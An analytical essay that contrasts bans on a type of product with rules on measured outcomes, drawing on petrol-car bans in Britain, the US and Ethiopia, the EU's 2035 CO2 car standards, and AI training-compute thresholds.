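# Banning AI systems by type or regulating their measured effects: lessons from petrol-car bans and emissions targets

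## Two kinds of rule: banning a type of product or limiting its effects

A government can reduce a harm by banning the type of product that causes it or by regulating the harm itself. To cut carbon dioxide from road traffic, for example, it can ban the sale of new petrol cars. It can also limit or tax what cars emit, and let carmakers and drivers choose among smaller engines, hybrids, electric cars and fewer trips. Governments have tried both. Legislatures now face a similar choice with artificial intelligence (AI). They can ban AI models above a certain size, or they can let developers build what they like and hold them responsible for the damage.

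A technology-specific rule forbids, limits or singles out products by what they contain or how they work, such as the type of engine in a car or the amount of computation behind an AI model. An outcome-based rule limits, prices or punishes a measured effect, such as grams of carbon dioxide or crashes per mile, and leaves open how to reduce it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "tech-specific" and "tech-neutral" rules, and recommends tech-neutral rules for AI in most cases.

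The usual economic reason for either kind of rule is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. In the textbook example, a factory's smoke drifts over the houses downwind. The owner pays for coal and labour but not for the smoke, and so makes too much of it. The US Environmental Protection Agency's manual for economists, EPA (2024), uses this example and also gives cases that are not externalities. One is the danger to a worker who knowingly takes a risky job for higher pay, because the worker has accepted the risk. Another is a price rise caused only by other people wanting the same thing.

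Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count higher household electricity bills near data centres among AI's external costs. Their example is AEP Ohio, a utility that told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of data-centre demand. The agency's definition would exclude price rises caused by higher demand alone. A better example is when a utility expands for data centres that then use less power than forecast, and recovers the cost from its other customers. Injury to a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is a clearer example than either.

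Harms are often hard to measure, so regulators instead regulate a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure. Litres of petrol can serve as a proxy for warming, and the size of an AI model as a proxy for how dangerous it might be. Petrol is a much better proxy, because burning a litre releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide in any engine, so a tax on petrol is almost exactly a tax on the emissions. A model's size has no such fixed relationship to the damage it later does.

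### Four points at which a rule can bite

A rule can apply to a product's inputs, its design, what the finished product can do, or the harm it causes.

| Point | Cars | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Petrol and diesel | Chips, and the computing done to train a model |
| Design | Combustion engine | Type of model, such as general-purpose or facial recognition |
| Ability | Grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in a test | Result in a test of, say, hacking skill |
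| Harm | Damage from a warmer climate | Deaths, thefts, losses |

Rules on input and design are mostly technology-specific, and rules on ability and harm are mostly outcome-based. Some rules don't fit neatly. For example, a carbon tax collected at the refinery applies to an input, but drivers experience it as a price on emissions. Environmental economists have long compared a similar range of instruments. Goulder et al. (1999) modelled and compared fuel taxes, mandated technologies, performance standards, emissions taxes and emissions permits.

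Even a measured ability is only an indirect guide to harm. A car that emits 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and covers 20,000 kilometres a year emits two tonnes. A less efficient car that emits 150 grams per kilometre and covers 5,000 kilometres emits 0.75 tonnes. A limit per kilometre favours the first car, although it emits more in total, and total emissions can rise under such a limit if people buy more cars or drive further. Tests of AI models have the same limitation, because a model's skill at hacking differs from the number of break-ins. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and the computing used in training as a more distant one.

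### The cost case for outcome targets

Economists have generally favoured rules that leave open how a target is met, because they can lower the total cost. Suppose two firms, A and B, each emit 20 tonnes of a pollutant, and the government wants to cut the total by 20 tonnes. A can cut its emissions for €20 a tonne, while B, which has older equipment, has to spend €100 a tonne. If the government orders each firm to cut 10 tonnes, A spends €200 and B spends €1,000, a total of €1,200. If A makes the whole cut, the same reduction costs €400.

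The government does not need to know which firm is which. It can give each firm permits for 10 tonnes and let them trade. At €50 a permit, A cuts all 20 tonnes, sells its 10 permits to B for €500 and ends up €100 ahead. B pays €500 and avoids €1,000 of work. A tax of €50 a tonne would produce the same cuts. (Whether to fix the price or the quantity starts to matter once costs are uncertain, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974.)

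The saving in this example comes from freedom over which firm makes the cut. The order to cut 10 tonnes each is already outcome-based, since both firms may choose their equipment, and it still costs €1,200. An order that also named the equipment could cost even more. So a fixed limit that every car must meet provides only part of the advantage that economists claim for taxes and tradable permits.

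The size of the saving depends on how much the firms' costs differ. If both faced costs of €60 a tonne, the bill would be €1,200 however they split the work. In practice costs tend to differ. EPA cites a textbook review of ten studies of air-pollution rules, eight of which found that prescriptive rules, including fixed limits as well as equipment mandates, cost substantially more than the cheapest strategy. Real trading schemes do not reach the cheapest strategy either. The best-known test is the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which began in 1995. EPA's *Regulatory and Non-Regulatory Approaches to Environmental Policy* (2021) reports estimates that its compliance costs were 15 to 90 per cent lower than those of an equally strict conventional rule, a range so wide that I would not rely on any single figure. Firms traded less than economists had expected, and railway deregulation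 helped to lower costs by making low-sulphur coal cheaper.

The sum also needs a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a cut by A can replace a cut by B. AI harms have no such unit. There is no agreed rate for weighing a stolen medical record against a road death, so a regulator cannot let one developer's caution offset another's recklessness.

### Reasons to name the technology

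Measuring the harm is sometimes too expensive. The agency advises regulating emissions rather than inputs unless emissions cost much more to monitor. Sulphur trading worked partly because power stations had instruments that measured their emissions continuously. Without such instruments, an inspector can still check whether a plant has installed a filter. Inspectors can also police a few oil refineries more easily than millions of motorists.

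The difficulty is worse for AI because some of the harms that worry people most have never happened and would be very large if they did. Liability is a weak deterrent against such harms. EPA notes that polluters can pay less than the damage they cause because victims cannot prove all of it or because the firm runs out of money. Wang and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators control access to the material and prescribe safety protocols for the plants because a meltdown is too severe and permanent to deal with afterwards.

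A second argument for banning petrol cars is that it speeds up the switch to battery cars. When a firm builds battery cars, its rivals learn from them too, but the firm earns nothing for what they learn. Similarly, each driver who uses a charging station lowers the other drivers' share of its cost. A carbon tax equal to the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide rewards neither effect, so with the tax alone the switch may come too slowly.

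This is a good argument for doing something beyond the tax, but a weaker one for a ban. The agency suggests public money for research and demonstration, and it warns against subsidies that pick one technology, because the government may not know which will turn out cheapest. The argument also applies only if there is a replacement whose cost can fall. Petrol cars have one, but it is much less obvious what would replace a banned class of AI model.

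A ban can also give investors more certainty. A company deciding whether to build a battery factory wants to know which cars buyers will be allowed to choose from in ten years, and a date in law is easier to plan around than a permit price that changes every day. Performance standards also create uncertainty, since regulators may need to tighten them repeatedly and firms cannot be sure by how much. But the date helps only to the extent that investors believe the next parliament will keep it.

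Flexibility has little to offer when the right amount of a harm is at or near zero, because little or no harm is left to allocate among producers. The agency cites its ban on most uses of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. It also says that strict limits on quantity may be preferable where damage jumps suddenly past some threshold. People who want to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in effect make this argument, and much of the dispute with them is over whether the facts fit it.

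A drawback of banning a type of product is substitution: when a rule removes an option or makes it more expensive, buyers or developers turn to another. Wang and colleagues describe how the European Union's law on genetically modified crops targeted plants altered by recombinant DNA technology, in which breeders insert or edit chosen genes. Seed producers switched to mutagenesis, exposing plants to radiation or chemicals that change genes at random and then selecting useful results. The new crops escaped the rule and may be as risky as the old ones, or riskier. A rule on the crops' measured effects would have avoided this loophole, but it would have needed someone able to measure them.

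A technical definition can cover harmless AI systems and miss harmful ones. A limit on computing, for example, might catch a harmless climate model but allow a program that spreads misinformation using little computing. Wang and colleagues would therefore use technical proxies only as a last resort, when a tech-neutral rule is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. The first two conditions are demanding but usable. The third adds little, because any good rule should meet it.

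### Training compute, and the difference between a ban and a trigger

Training compute is the main proxy in AI law. The kind of AI model behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text or other data, until the model predicts the data well. Each adjustment requires adding and multiplying decimal numbers. A single addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train the model.

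The totals are hard to picture. A common legal threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is ten trillion trillion calculations. A chip that performed a thousand trillion of them every second, without a pause, would need about 317 years. Ten thousand such chips working together would need less than twelve days. (FLOP per second measures the speed of the chips. The thresholds discussed here count the total, and a slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one if it runs for longer.)

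*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is a practical measure because it correlates with what models can do, developers can count it early in a model's development, and outsiders can verify it. Abilities can be tested only once there is a model to test. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and argues that it should not by itself determine what safety measures a developer must take. Compute has become a weaker proxy as developers have found ways to get more from a model after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more computing on each answer.

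A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which legal duties or a prohibition apply. A ban forbids models above the threshold, while a trigger leaves them legal but requires duties such as testing them or reporting accidents. A rule based on engine type can likewise ban petrol cars or impose duties on them. For example, a law requiring every petrol car to pass a yearly exhaust test singles out petrol cars, but whether a car passes depends on its measured emissions.

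Most compute thresholds in force trigger further requirements. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which can lead to extra risk-management duties. An American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until the government revoked it.

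California passed a law on the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York followed that December. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the core duty, which is that large developers of models above 10^26 operations must write, publish and follow a safety framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The test for which developers are covered was open to negotiation, and an earlier version of the New York bill applied to those spending more than $100 million a year on computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

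Outright bans above a compute level exist mainly in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight schemes for international agreements on AI. Some of the thresholds it lists forbid an activity above levels between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, while others only trigger licensing or monitoring.

Compute has to be a better proxy for risk when a threshold caps training than when it only triggers further checks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", which seems right for a trigger. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a harmless weather-forecasting model. Under a trigger, the developer has to do some paperwork and perhaps some testing, and the test results can show that the model is harmless. Under a strict cap of 10^25 FLOP, the model is never trained,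 so nobody can test whether it is harmless.

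## A sales ban on petrol cars, modelled for Britain and the United States

Britain plans to end sales of new cars that run only on petrol or diesel in 2030, but carmakers may sell new hybrids until 2035. A hybrid has a petrol engine, a small electric motor and a battery that charges as the car drives. A plug-in hybrid has a larger battery that the driver can also charge from a socket, and a battery car has no engine. The ban is technology-specific, so its effect on emissions depends on which of the remaining types people buy.

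In *The consequences of a British combustion engine ban* (2025), the Oxford economist Augustus Smith built a statistical model of the British car market. He removed every car with only a combustion engine from the 2023 line-up and estimated that people would mostly have bought hybrids instead.

### How the model predicts substitution

In the model, each household gives every car on sale a score. The score rises with qualities such as size and power and falls with price. It also includes a term for appeal that the data do not record, such as good looks, and a random term for the household's own quirks. The household buys the car with the highest score, or buys no new car. Under a standard assumption about the random term, the chance that a household picks car j is

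exp(V_j) / (1 + Σ exp(V_k))

Here V_j is the score of car j without the random term, the sum runs over all cars on sale, and the 1 stands for buying no new car.

If a ban removes some cars, a household's chances of choosing the remaining options rise in proportion. Suppose a household has a 60 per cent chance of buying a petrol car, 20 per cent a hybrid, 5 per cent a battery car and 15 per cent nothing new. Without petrol cars, its chances become 50 per cent for a hybrid, 12.5 per cent for a battery car and 37.5 per cent for nothing new. The ban has little effect on a household that already had a 75 per cent chance of buying a battery car. Smith averaged over many simulated households with different incomes and tastes, and most of the likely petrol buyers resembled the first household.

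Smith estimates buyers' tastes from sales of 458 car models between 2001 and 2023. When a model appears, disappears or changes price, the effect on other models' sales shows which cars buyers treat as alternatives. Household surveys show what people on different incomes buy. In these estimates, a 1 per cent rise in the price of a petrol Mini Cooper raises sales of the Toyota Prius, a hybrid, by 0.11 per cent, but sales of the Skoda Enyaq, a battery car, by only 0.02 per cent.

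The model estimates that buyers prefer cars that cost more to run, which looks wrong. Smith suggests that running cost may be a proxy for luxury. With this estimate, the model cannot show drivers switching to battery cars in response to higher petrol prices.

### What a ban in 2023 would have done

Smith removed 105 models, left 72, and let carmakers reset their prices to suit the new competition.

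| Type of car | Share of new sales before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol or diesel only | 65% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 13% | 61% |
| Battery | 17% | 27% |
| Plug-in hybrid | 5% | 12% |

Total sales of new cars fall by about a fifth, so battery car sales rise by only about 28 per cent. Hybrid makers raise their prices because they have lost their closest competitors.

Smith calculated emissions from sales using each model's official test result and mileages from about a million odometer records, which British garages collect at the yearly roadworthiness test. Emissions from new cars fall from 13.0 to 7.3 million tonnes. Smith gives this as a fall of 50 per cent, but the totals give 44 per cent.

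Even 44 per cent is an overestimate, because Smith assumes that electricity for charging produces no emissions and that nobody drives more when driving gets cheaper. The calculation also counts a household that gives up on buying a new car as a full saving, although many would keep driving an old one. Emissions per new car sold fall by only about 30 per cent. Most popular hybrids emit more than 100 grams per kilometre, much like the cleanest petrol cars. On motorways, the difference between hybrids and petrol cars nearly disappears, according to the consumer group Which? in *The environmental truth about the 2030 petrol and diesel car ban*.

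Smith measured buyers' loss as the payment that would leave them as well off as before the ban, which is £1,278 per prospective buyer in 2015 prices. Carmakers lose another £134 in profit, while the climate benefit is worth £237 at the British government's value of £252 a tonne. The net welfare cost is £1,175 per prospective buyer. Buyers and firms together give up about £6 for every £1 of climate benefit, or roughly £1,400 a tonne.

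The poorest fifth of households lose £1,051 each, about 9 per cent of a year's income. The richest fifth lose £1,240, but this is only 1.5 per cent of their income. Poorer buyers are more sensitive to price, and the average battery car cost nearly £15,000 more than the average petrol car in 2023.

The ban also shifts the incentive to develop new cars towards hybrids, which works against its purpose. Before the ban, Ford would earn about £72 million a year from adding a typical battery car to its range and £34 million from adding a typical hybrid. After the ban, the battery car would earn £91 million and the hybrid £139 million. Of the thirty brands in the market, only Tesla and Dacia would earn more from a new battery car than from a new hybrid.

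Banning hybrids as well, so that only battery cars were sold, would fix this. But with buyers' current tastes, sales of new cars would fall by more than 60 per cent and the welfare cost would be three times as high.

### Taxes and subsidies in the same model

Smith then replaced the ban with a 16 per cent sales tax on petrol and diesel cars and a 10 per cent subsidy for battery cars and plug-in hybrids. The tax revenue roughly covers the subsidy. This package gives about half of the ban's climate benefit at 15 per cent of the cost, according to Smith, though the figures of £149 and £1,175 per prospective buyer give nearer 13 per cent. It achieves more per pound because the subsidy makes battery cars cheaper relative to hybrids, which the ban does not do. With the package, all but five brands would earn more from a new battery car than from a new hybrid.

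Matching the ban's full reduction takes a 32 per cent tax and a 25 per cent subsidy, with a welfare cost 75 per cent as large as the ban's. The government would also pay about £1,700 per prospective buyer, or more than £9 billion a year, which Smith considers out of the question. The climate benefit alone does not cover the welfare cost of any of these packages. Of the policies Smith reports, only subsidies of 5 or 10 per cent without a tax have a climate benefit greater than their welfare cost, and the difference is less than £10 a buyer.

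The tax and the subsidy are technology-specific too, since they depend on the type of engine and not on how much a particular car emits. Smith avoided a tax on measured emissions because carmakers cheat on emissions tests, and a higher fuel tax because British governments have frozen fuel duty since 2011. The result is therefore evidence that taxing or subsidising a technology can be cheaper than banning one, but not that outcome-based rules work better. Smith's closest policy to an emissions rule is a ban on petrol and diesel cars that emit more than 150 grams per kilometre. It costs £4.76 per £1 of climate benefit, somewhat less than the full ban, but achieves only a fifth of the reduction because buyers switch to slightly cleaner petrol cars.

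Smith also leaves out Britain's sales mandate, which limits hybrids' share of sales. The government set it in 2023. According to the transport research group New AutoMotive, zero-emission cars had to make up 22 per cent of each carmaker's sales in 2024, rising to 80 per cent by 2030. A firm that falls short can buy credits from a rival or pay £15,000 per missing car. Under those targets, hybrids could not reach 61 per cent of sales in 2030 unless carmakers paid heavily. But the government weakened the mandate in 2025. In *Government at risk of £13.8bn ‘Dieselgate 2’ over plug-in hybrids*, Colin Walker of the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a think tank, argues that the change pushes carmakers towards plug-in hybrids.

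### When a ban helps, and when it does great harm

Smith's model covers a single year. *The Electric Vehicle Transition and the Economics of Banning Gasoline Vehicles* (Holland, Mansur and Yates, 2020) models the American car fleet over 70 years from 2005. In the model, about one car in fifteen wears out each year. A petrol car costs $35,000 to build, and an electric car costs about $22,000 more in 2005, a gap that shrinks by about 6 per cent a year. The economists calculate the best path for society, counting pollution, and then measure how far the market falls short of it with and without various policies.

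Their figures imply that a petrol car costs its owner about $6,820 a year, including wear, interest, fuel and repairs. Its pollution costs other people another $345. Suppose electric cars have become cheap and almost everyone drives one. If anyone would still pay more than about $7,170 a year for a petrol car, society gains from building that car even after counting its pollution, and a permanent ban does harm. If nobody would pay $6,820, petrol cars disappear without a ban, though a ban might speed this up. The market keeps producing petrol cars at a net loss to society only for buyers who would pay between $6,820 and $7,170.

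The case for a ban depends on how readily drivers accept an electric car in place of a petrol one. The economists measured this with the cross-price elasticity, the percentage by which demand for petrol cars rises when electric cars become 1 per cent more expensive. Data from 2014 and earlier gave an elasticity of only 0.01, but most electric cars then had a short range, so the economists also tried values of 2, 5.5 and 8.

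The table gives the welfare cost of each kind of policy when a regulator believes the elasticity is 5.5 and chooses the best policy of that kind for that value. Each column is a possible true elasticity. Costs are in billions of dollars over the 70 years, compared with the best possible path.

| Policy | True value 0.01 | 2 | 5.5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 18.5 | 20.9 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
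| Subsidy of $1,419 per electric car | 22.4 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| Ban on making petrol cars from mid-2026 | 1,242 | 144 | 18.7 | 20.5 |
| Quota of 161 million petrol cars in total | 1,386 | 148 | 8.7 | 12.2 |

Compared with doing nothing, the ban saves about $10 billion if the regulator is right but costs $123 billion more if the true value is 2. If those are the only two possibilities, the regulator would need to be more than 92 per cent sure of the higher value to expect a net saving from the ban. The subsidy saves nearly as much when the regulator is right and does little damage when the regulator is wrong.

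Part of the ban's cost comes from a rush to buy petrol cars before it takes effect. Cars last for years, so people who expect to want a petrol car in 2027 buy one in 2026, and production spikes just before the deadline. The model leaves out limits on factory capacity, which would make the spike smaller.

The quota avoids the rush. The government issues a fixed number of permits, one for each petrol car, and carmakers can use them, save them or sell them. Every car built uses up a permit that would be worth money later, so the cost of making petrol cars rises from the start and production declines gradually. The United States used a similar scheme to remove lead from petrol in the 1980s. When the regulator has judged substitutability correctly, the quota's welfare cost is less than half that of the ban or the subsidy. But once the permits run out, the quota is a ban, which is why it does so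 badly if drivers have no good alternative. (The quota is also technology-specific, since it counts petrol cars and not their emissions.)

The working paper's summary reported that a ban and a subsidy would do about equally well. The summary of the published version, Holland, Mansur and Yates (2021), leads with the finding that a ban at current levels of substitutability would have a large welfare cost, and it recommends the subsidy as the safer choice in case of misjudgement. The change is largely one of emphasis, since the working paper had already reported the danger of a mistaken ban. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Holland, Mansur and Yates put the yearly loss from a ban with poor substitutes at about twice the yearly pollution damage from all passenger vehicles.

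These results depend on the assumed damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which the economists put at $45 and Smith at £252. At $200 a tonne, the welfare cost of doing nothing rises from $29 billion to $256 billion (for an elasticity of 5.5), and a well-timed ban cuts that by almost $100 billion. A complete phase-out of petrol cars then becomes the best policy once the elasticity reaches a value between 3 and 4, instead of a little above 5. At an elasticity of 2, the damage would have to be $516 a tonne for a complete phase-out to be best.

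However, Holland, Mansur and Yates (2020) found in their online appendix that a full tax on carbon damage cuts the welfare cost to $0.8 billion, and that adding a ban or a quota to the tax brings no further improvement.

### Learning, and whether anyone believes the date

Neither model captures well how a firm deadline might speed up investment in batteries and charging, and so change what drivers want. Smith holds costs and tastes fixed. In the main American model, electric cars get cheaper on a set schedule, regardless of policy or investment.

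Holland and colleagues also tested a version of the model with learning. From lithium-ion battery prices between 1991 and 2015, they estimated that each doubling of total production cuts the price by about 10 per cent, on top of a fall of about 6 per cent a year. Learning moves the best year to start making electric cars from 2027 to 2019. At an elasticity of 5.5, the ban now has a lower welfare cost than the subsidy ($16.7 billion against $20.0 billion), and the quota still has the lowest, at $9.3 billion. This version probably understates the case for intervention, because it leaves out what firms learn for free from their rivals.

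That is a good reason to get more battery cars built, but in Smith's model a ban that allows hybrids steers carmakers towards hybrids instead. A ban that also covered hybrids would push them harder towards battery cars. British scenarios from UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre, show the largest emission savings when the ban covers petrol cars, hybrids and plug-in hybrids by 2030 and people also change how they travel. These scenarios estimate the emissions that follow from a given phase-out date, but provide little information about what buyers would give up to meet it.

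The American model also assumes that everyone knows the date and trusts it. In Britain the date has been 2040, then 2030, then 2035, then 2030 again. The Conservatives have promised to drop the ban if they return to power (Sen, 2026, *The Conservatives have pledged to ditch the 2030 ban on petrol vehicles*). Carmakers redesign a car every five to eight years, so one they start selling now may outlast two or three versions of the policy. Smith cites a count showing that the number of hybrid models on offer was set to grow by 43 per cent between 2024 and 2025. This fits Smith's prediction about profits, but cautious firms would also offer more hybrids if they did not trust the date.

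### Ethiopia's import ban

In January 2024 Ethiopia's government barred imports of petrol and diesel cars with immediate effect. Because the country makes few cars, this was close to a ban on new petrol and diesel cars. The database Climate Change Laws of the World describes prohibitively high duties on combustion cars and duty-free entry for electric cars and hybrids. *Ethiopia’s shift to electric transport accelerates after import ban*, in the trade publication Dealerfloor, instead gives a duty of 15 per cent on fully assembled electric cars and none on kits for local assembly.

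The main aim was to save foreign currency. Ethiopia spends about $6 billion a year on imported oil and earns only about $10 billion from exports, according to Liu (2026), reporting from Addis Ababa for Chinese state media. It had defaulted on its foreign debt in 2023. Engine type is a good proxy for foreign currency use because petrol cars burn imported fuel, while battery cars can run on power from Ethiopia's own dams.

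*Electric Vehicle Sales Boom as Ethiopia Bans Fossil-Fuel Car Imports* (Tadesse and Rathi, 2026) reports that electric vehicles have gone from less than 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent of all vehicles on Ethiopia's roads. The German broadcaster DW counts more than 100,000 among 1.2 million registered vehicles, which would be over 8 per cent. An agency report in the Oman Observer, *Do Ethiopians dream of electric cars?* (2025), had given the 100,000 figure months earlier, so it is probably a round estimate. The share was able to rise quickly because Ethiopia has only about one vehicle per hundred people.

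The ban was not the only reason people bought electric cars. The government cut duties on them at the same time, and fuel prices have more than tripled since 2022. During the worst of the 2026 fuel crisis, Liu writes, drivers queued for up to two days to fill a tank. Many of them would have wanted an electric car even without the ban.

Charging has lagged behind. Hochet-Bodin (2024), in Le Monde, found a single public charging station in Ethiopia eight months after the ban. A later page on a California state senator's website, *Ethiopia bans import of gas cars!*, gives the number as just over 100 and says about half the population lacks electricity. That is still only one station for roughly every 1,000 electric cars. In October 2026 Capital Newspaper, in *Ethiopia to electrify strategic Djibouti Trade Corridor with Multi-Million-Dollar EV Infrastructure Plan*, reported a plan for chargers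 along the main trade route to the sea.

Importers could still bring in petrol cars as kits and assemble them locally until the government extended the ban to kits in 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Ethiopia Updates ICE Vehicle Import Ban* (2025).

The least certain effect is on used cars, which Smith's model leaves out and which most Ethiopian drivers previously bought. Dealerfloor reports that the duty changes narrowed the price gap between new electric cars and used cars. Electric cars may have become cheaper, used petrol cars may have become more expensive, or both. If used petrol cars did become more expensive, their owners have more reason to keep repairing them, and the roughly one million already in the country will stay on the road longer.

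## The European Union's 2035 rule for new cars

The European Union (EU) has a law that would end sales of new petrol cars in 2035 without mentioning engines. It limits the average carbon dioxide that a carmaker's new cars emit from the tailpipe in an official test. The required cut, relative to a 2021 reference level of about 110 grams per kilometre, is 15 per cent from 2025, 55 per cent from 2030 and 100 per cent from 2035. Members of the European Parliament approved the 2035 target in February 2023 by 340 votes to 279, according to the European Parliament's *Fit for 55*.

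The rule is formally outcome-based, since a carmaker may sell any engine as long as its cars' average emissions are low enough. In 2030 the limit will be 49.5 grams of CO2 per kilometre, so a firm could sell 45 petrol cars at 110 grams for every 55 battery cars, which count as zero. As the limit falls, petrol cars can make up a smaller share of sales. A 100 per cent cut works as a ban on an engine type, because only battery and hydrogen cars can meet a limit of zero.

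Carmakers can technically avoid the ban by paying a fine. A firm over its limit pays €95 per excess gram of CO2 per kilometre for every car it sold. At a limit of zero, a petrol car that emits 110 grams per kilometre would cost its maker €10,450. Over 240,000 kilometres, the lifetime distance that EU officials assume, the car would emit about 26 tonnes, so the fine is roughly €400 a tonne. The buyer of a €200,000 sports car might pay the extra €10,450, but a small family car would become so expensive that few people would buy it.

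Carmakers may also pool their fleets, so a firm with many battery cars can offset emissions from a rival's petrol cars for a fee. This gives the rule part of the advantage of tradable permits.

The average limit also restricts sales of ordinary hybrids better than Britain's ban does. In Smith's British model, hybrids took most of the sales that petrol cars lost. Under a limit of 11 grams, hybrids that emit 100 grams could make up at most 11 per cent of a carmaker's sales.

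### From a 100 per cent cut to 87.5 per cent

In 2025 battery cars made up about 17 per cent of new cars sold in the EU, and most of the car industry said the 2035 target was out of reach. The first concession gave carmakers more time without changing the targets. In May 2025 Parliament voted 458 to 101 to let them meet the 2025 limit as an average over 2025 to 2027, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emissions*.

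In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU body that drafts its laws, proposed lowering the 2035 emissions cut from 100 to 90 per cent. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would require carmakers to compensate for the remaining 10 per cent with credits for low-carbon steel and renewable fuels. The Commission presented this as more "technology-neutral".

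Several parts of the proposal are more technology-specific than the law they would amend. The steel would earn credits only if EU steelworks made it. A small battery car made in the EU would count as 1.3 cars until 2034, which would lower a carmaker's calculated average. If 30 of the 55 battery cars sold by the firm above qualified, they would count as 39. With its 45 petrol cars unchanged, the firm's average would fall from 49.5 to 45.4 grams. It could then sell about seven more petrol cars and still meet the limit.

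Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before the law changes. Massimiliano Salini, an Italian member of the centre-right European People's Party, is in charge of Parliament's text. His first version, *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (Salini, 2026), kept the 90 per cent cut but let credits count towards it, up to 10 points for fuels and 7 for steel. On 15 October France and Germany agreed on a 90 per cent cut with no compensation. Parliament's environment committee voted on 4 November for 87.5 per cent, by 48 to 30 with two abstentions. Leroy (2026), in *Industrie automobile*, found the committee's text more favourable to carmakers than the Franco-German deal.

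| Version | Cut in 2035 | Credits | Largest share of petrol cars at 110 grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of 2023 | 100% | None | 0% |
| Commission, December 2025 | 90% | Must cover the other 10 points | 10% |
| Salini's draft, May 2026 | 90% | Up to 17 points count towards the cut | 27% |
| France and Germany, October 2026 | 90% | None | 10% |
| Environment committee, November 2026 | 87.5% | Cover up to 7.5 points | 12.5% |

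The last column assumes that every other car is a battery car and that the carmaker earns all the credits it can. It leaves out cars that run only on approved renewable and low-carbon fuels, which the committee would also class as zero-emission vehicles, although they still emit carbon dioxide from the tailpipe. There would be no limit on the number of these cars. Leroy reports that they would need devices that block or detect ordinary fuel. In March 2023, Germany's government demanded a similar provision for synthetic fuels and held up the law's final approval until the Commission promised one.

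The Council was still divided in June, according to its progress report *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Some governments wanted to keep the 100 per cent cut, some would accept 90 per cent only without full compensation, and others wanted a smaller cut. Most supported averaging over three years. The full Parliament expects to vote on its negotiating position at its December session, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree, the 100 per cent cut remains the law.

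### How the steel credits count

A steel credit could affect the number of petrol cars by letting a carmaker's cars emit more than the limit, or by imposing an extra obligation on emissions that the limit already allows.

The Commission chose the extra duty. Its text sets two limits on a carmaker's average emissions from 2035. The average must not exceed 11 grams, which is 10 per cent of the 2021 level, and it must not exceed the sum of the carmaker's fuel and steel credits. Steel credits can cover at most 7 per cent of the 2021 level and fuel credits at most 3 per cent. Suppose a firm sells 100,000 cars that average 11 grams and earns credits worth 8 grams. It meets the first limit but has 3 uncovered grams, so it pays 3 × €95 × 100,000, or €28.5 million. If it earned twice as many credits, it would pay nothing, but it still could not sell more petrol cars.

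The European Commission's annex sets out how to convert the carbon dioxide saved by using clean steel into grams per kilometre. A carmaker multiplies the carbon dioxide saved per tonne of steel by the tonnes used, then divides by the number of cars sold and their lifetime distance. Full use of the 7 points means 7.7 grams per kilometre, or about 1.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per car over 240,000 kilometres. If a tonne of clean steel saves 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, each car would need more than 900 kilograms of it, which is about all the steel in an average car. The number of cars sold includes battery cars, so a firm would have to use clean steel across its whole fleet for one in ten of the cars it sells to be petrol.

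It is hard to ensure that the savings from low-carbon steel are real. Steel made from recycled scrap already has much lower emissions than steel made from iron ore, and the supply of scrap is limited. If carmakers buy the scrap steel that builders would have used, builders buy more steel made from ore, and total emissions stay about the same. In *Low-carbon steel credits in the EU cars CO₂ standards*, the campaign group Transport & Environment therefore asks for priority for steel made from ore and a baseline that accounts for scrap content. The Commission has postponed defining low-carbon steel. Its summary of its impact assessment lists fuels, plug-in hybrids, averaging and extra credit for small electric cars among the options studied, but not steel.

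The fuel credits require even less of carmakers. The Commission would calculate them from the renewable fuel sold for road transport across the EU, so a firm would receive them whatever it did. EU law already obliges fuel suppliers to sell some advanced biofuels. In the Council's report, governments that oppose the credits argue that the scheme would bring no additional emissions cuts and would divert fuel from aircraft and ships, which have fewer alternatives.

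The role of the credits is less clear in the committee's version. Leroy says carmakers could compensate for up to 7.5 points of emissions and would not have to compensate for another 5. Salini told reporters that the text allows new combustion cars "without compensation obligations". If compensating for the 7.5 points is voluntary, a carmaker that has already cut emissions by 87.5 per cent has no reason to pay more for clean steel. Eurofer, the steelmakers' association, still expects the vote to create demand for cleaner steel, according to *ENVI proposal could spur automotive clean steel demand* (Haas, 2026).

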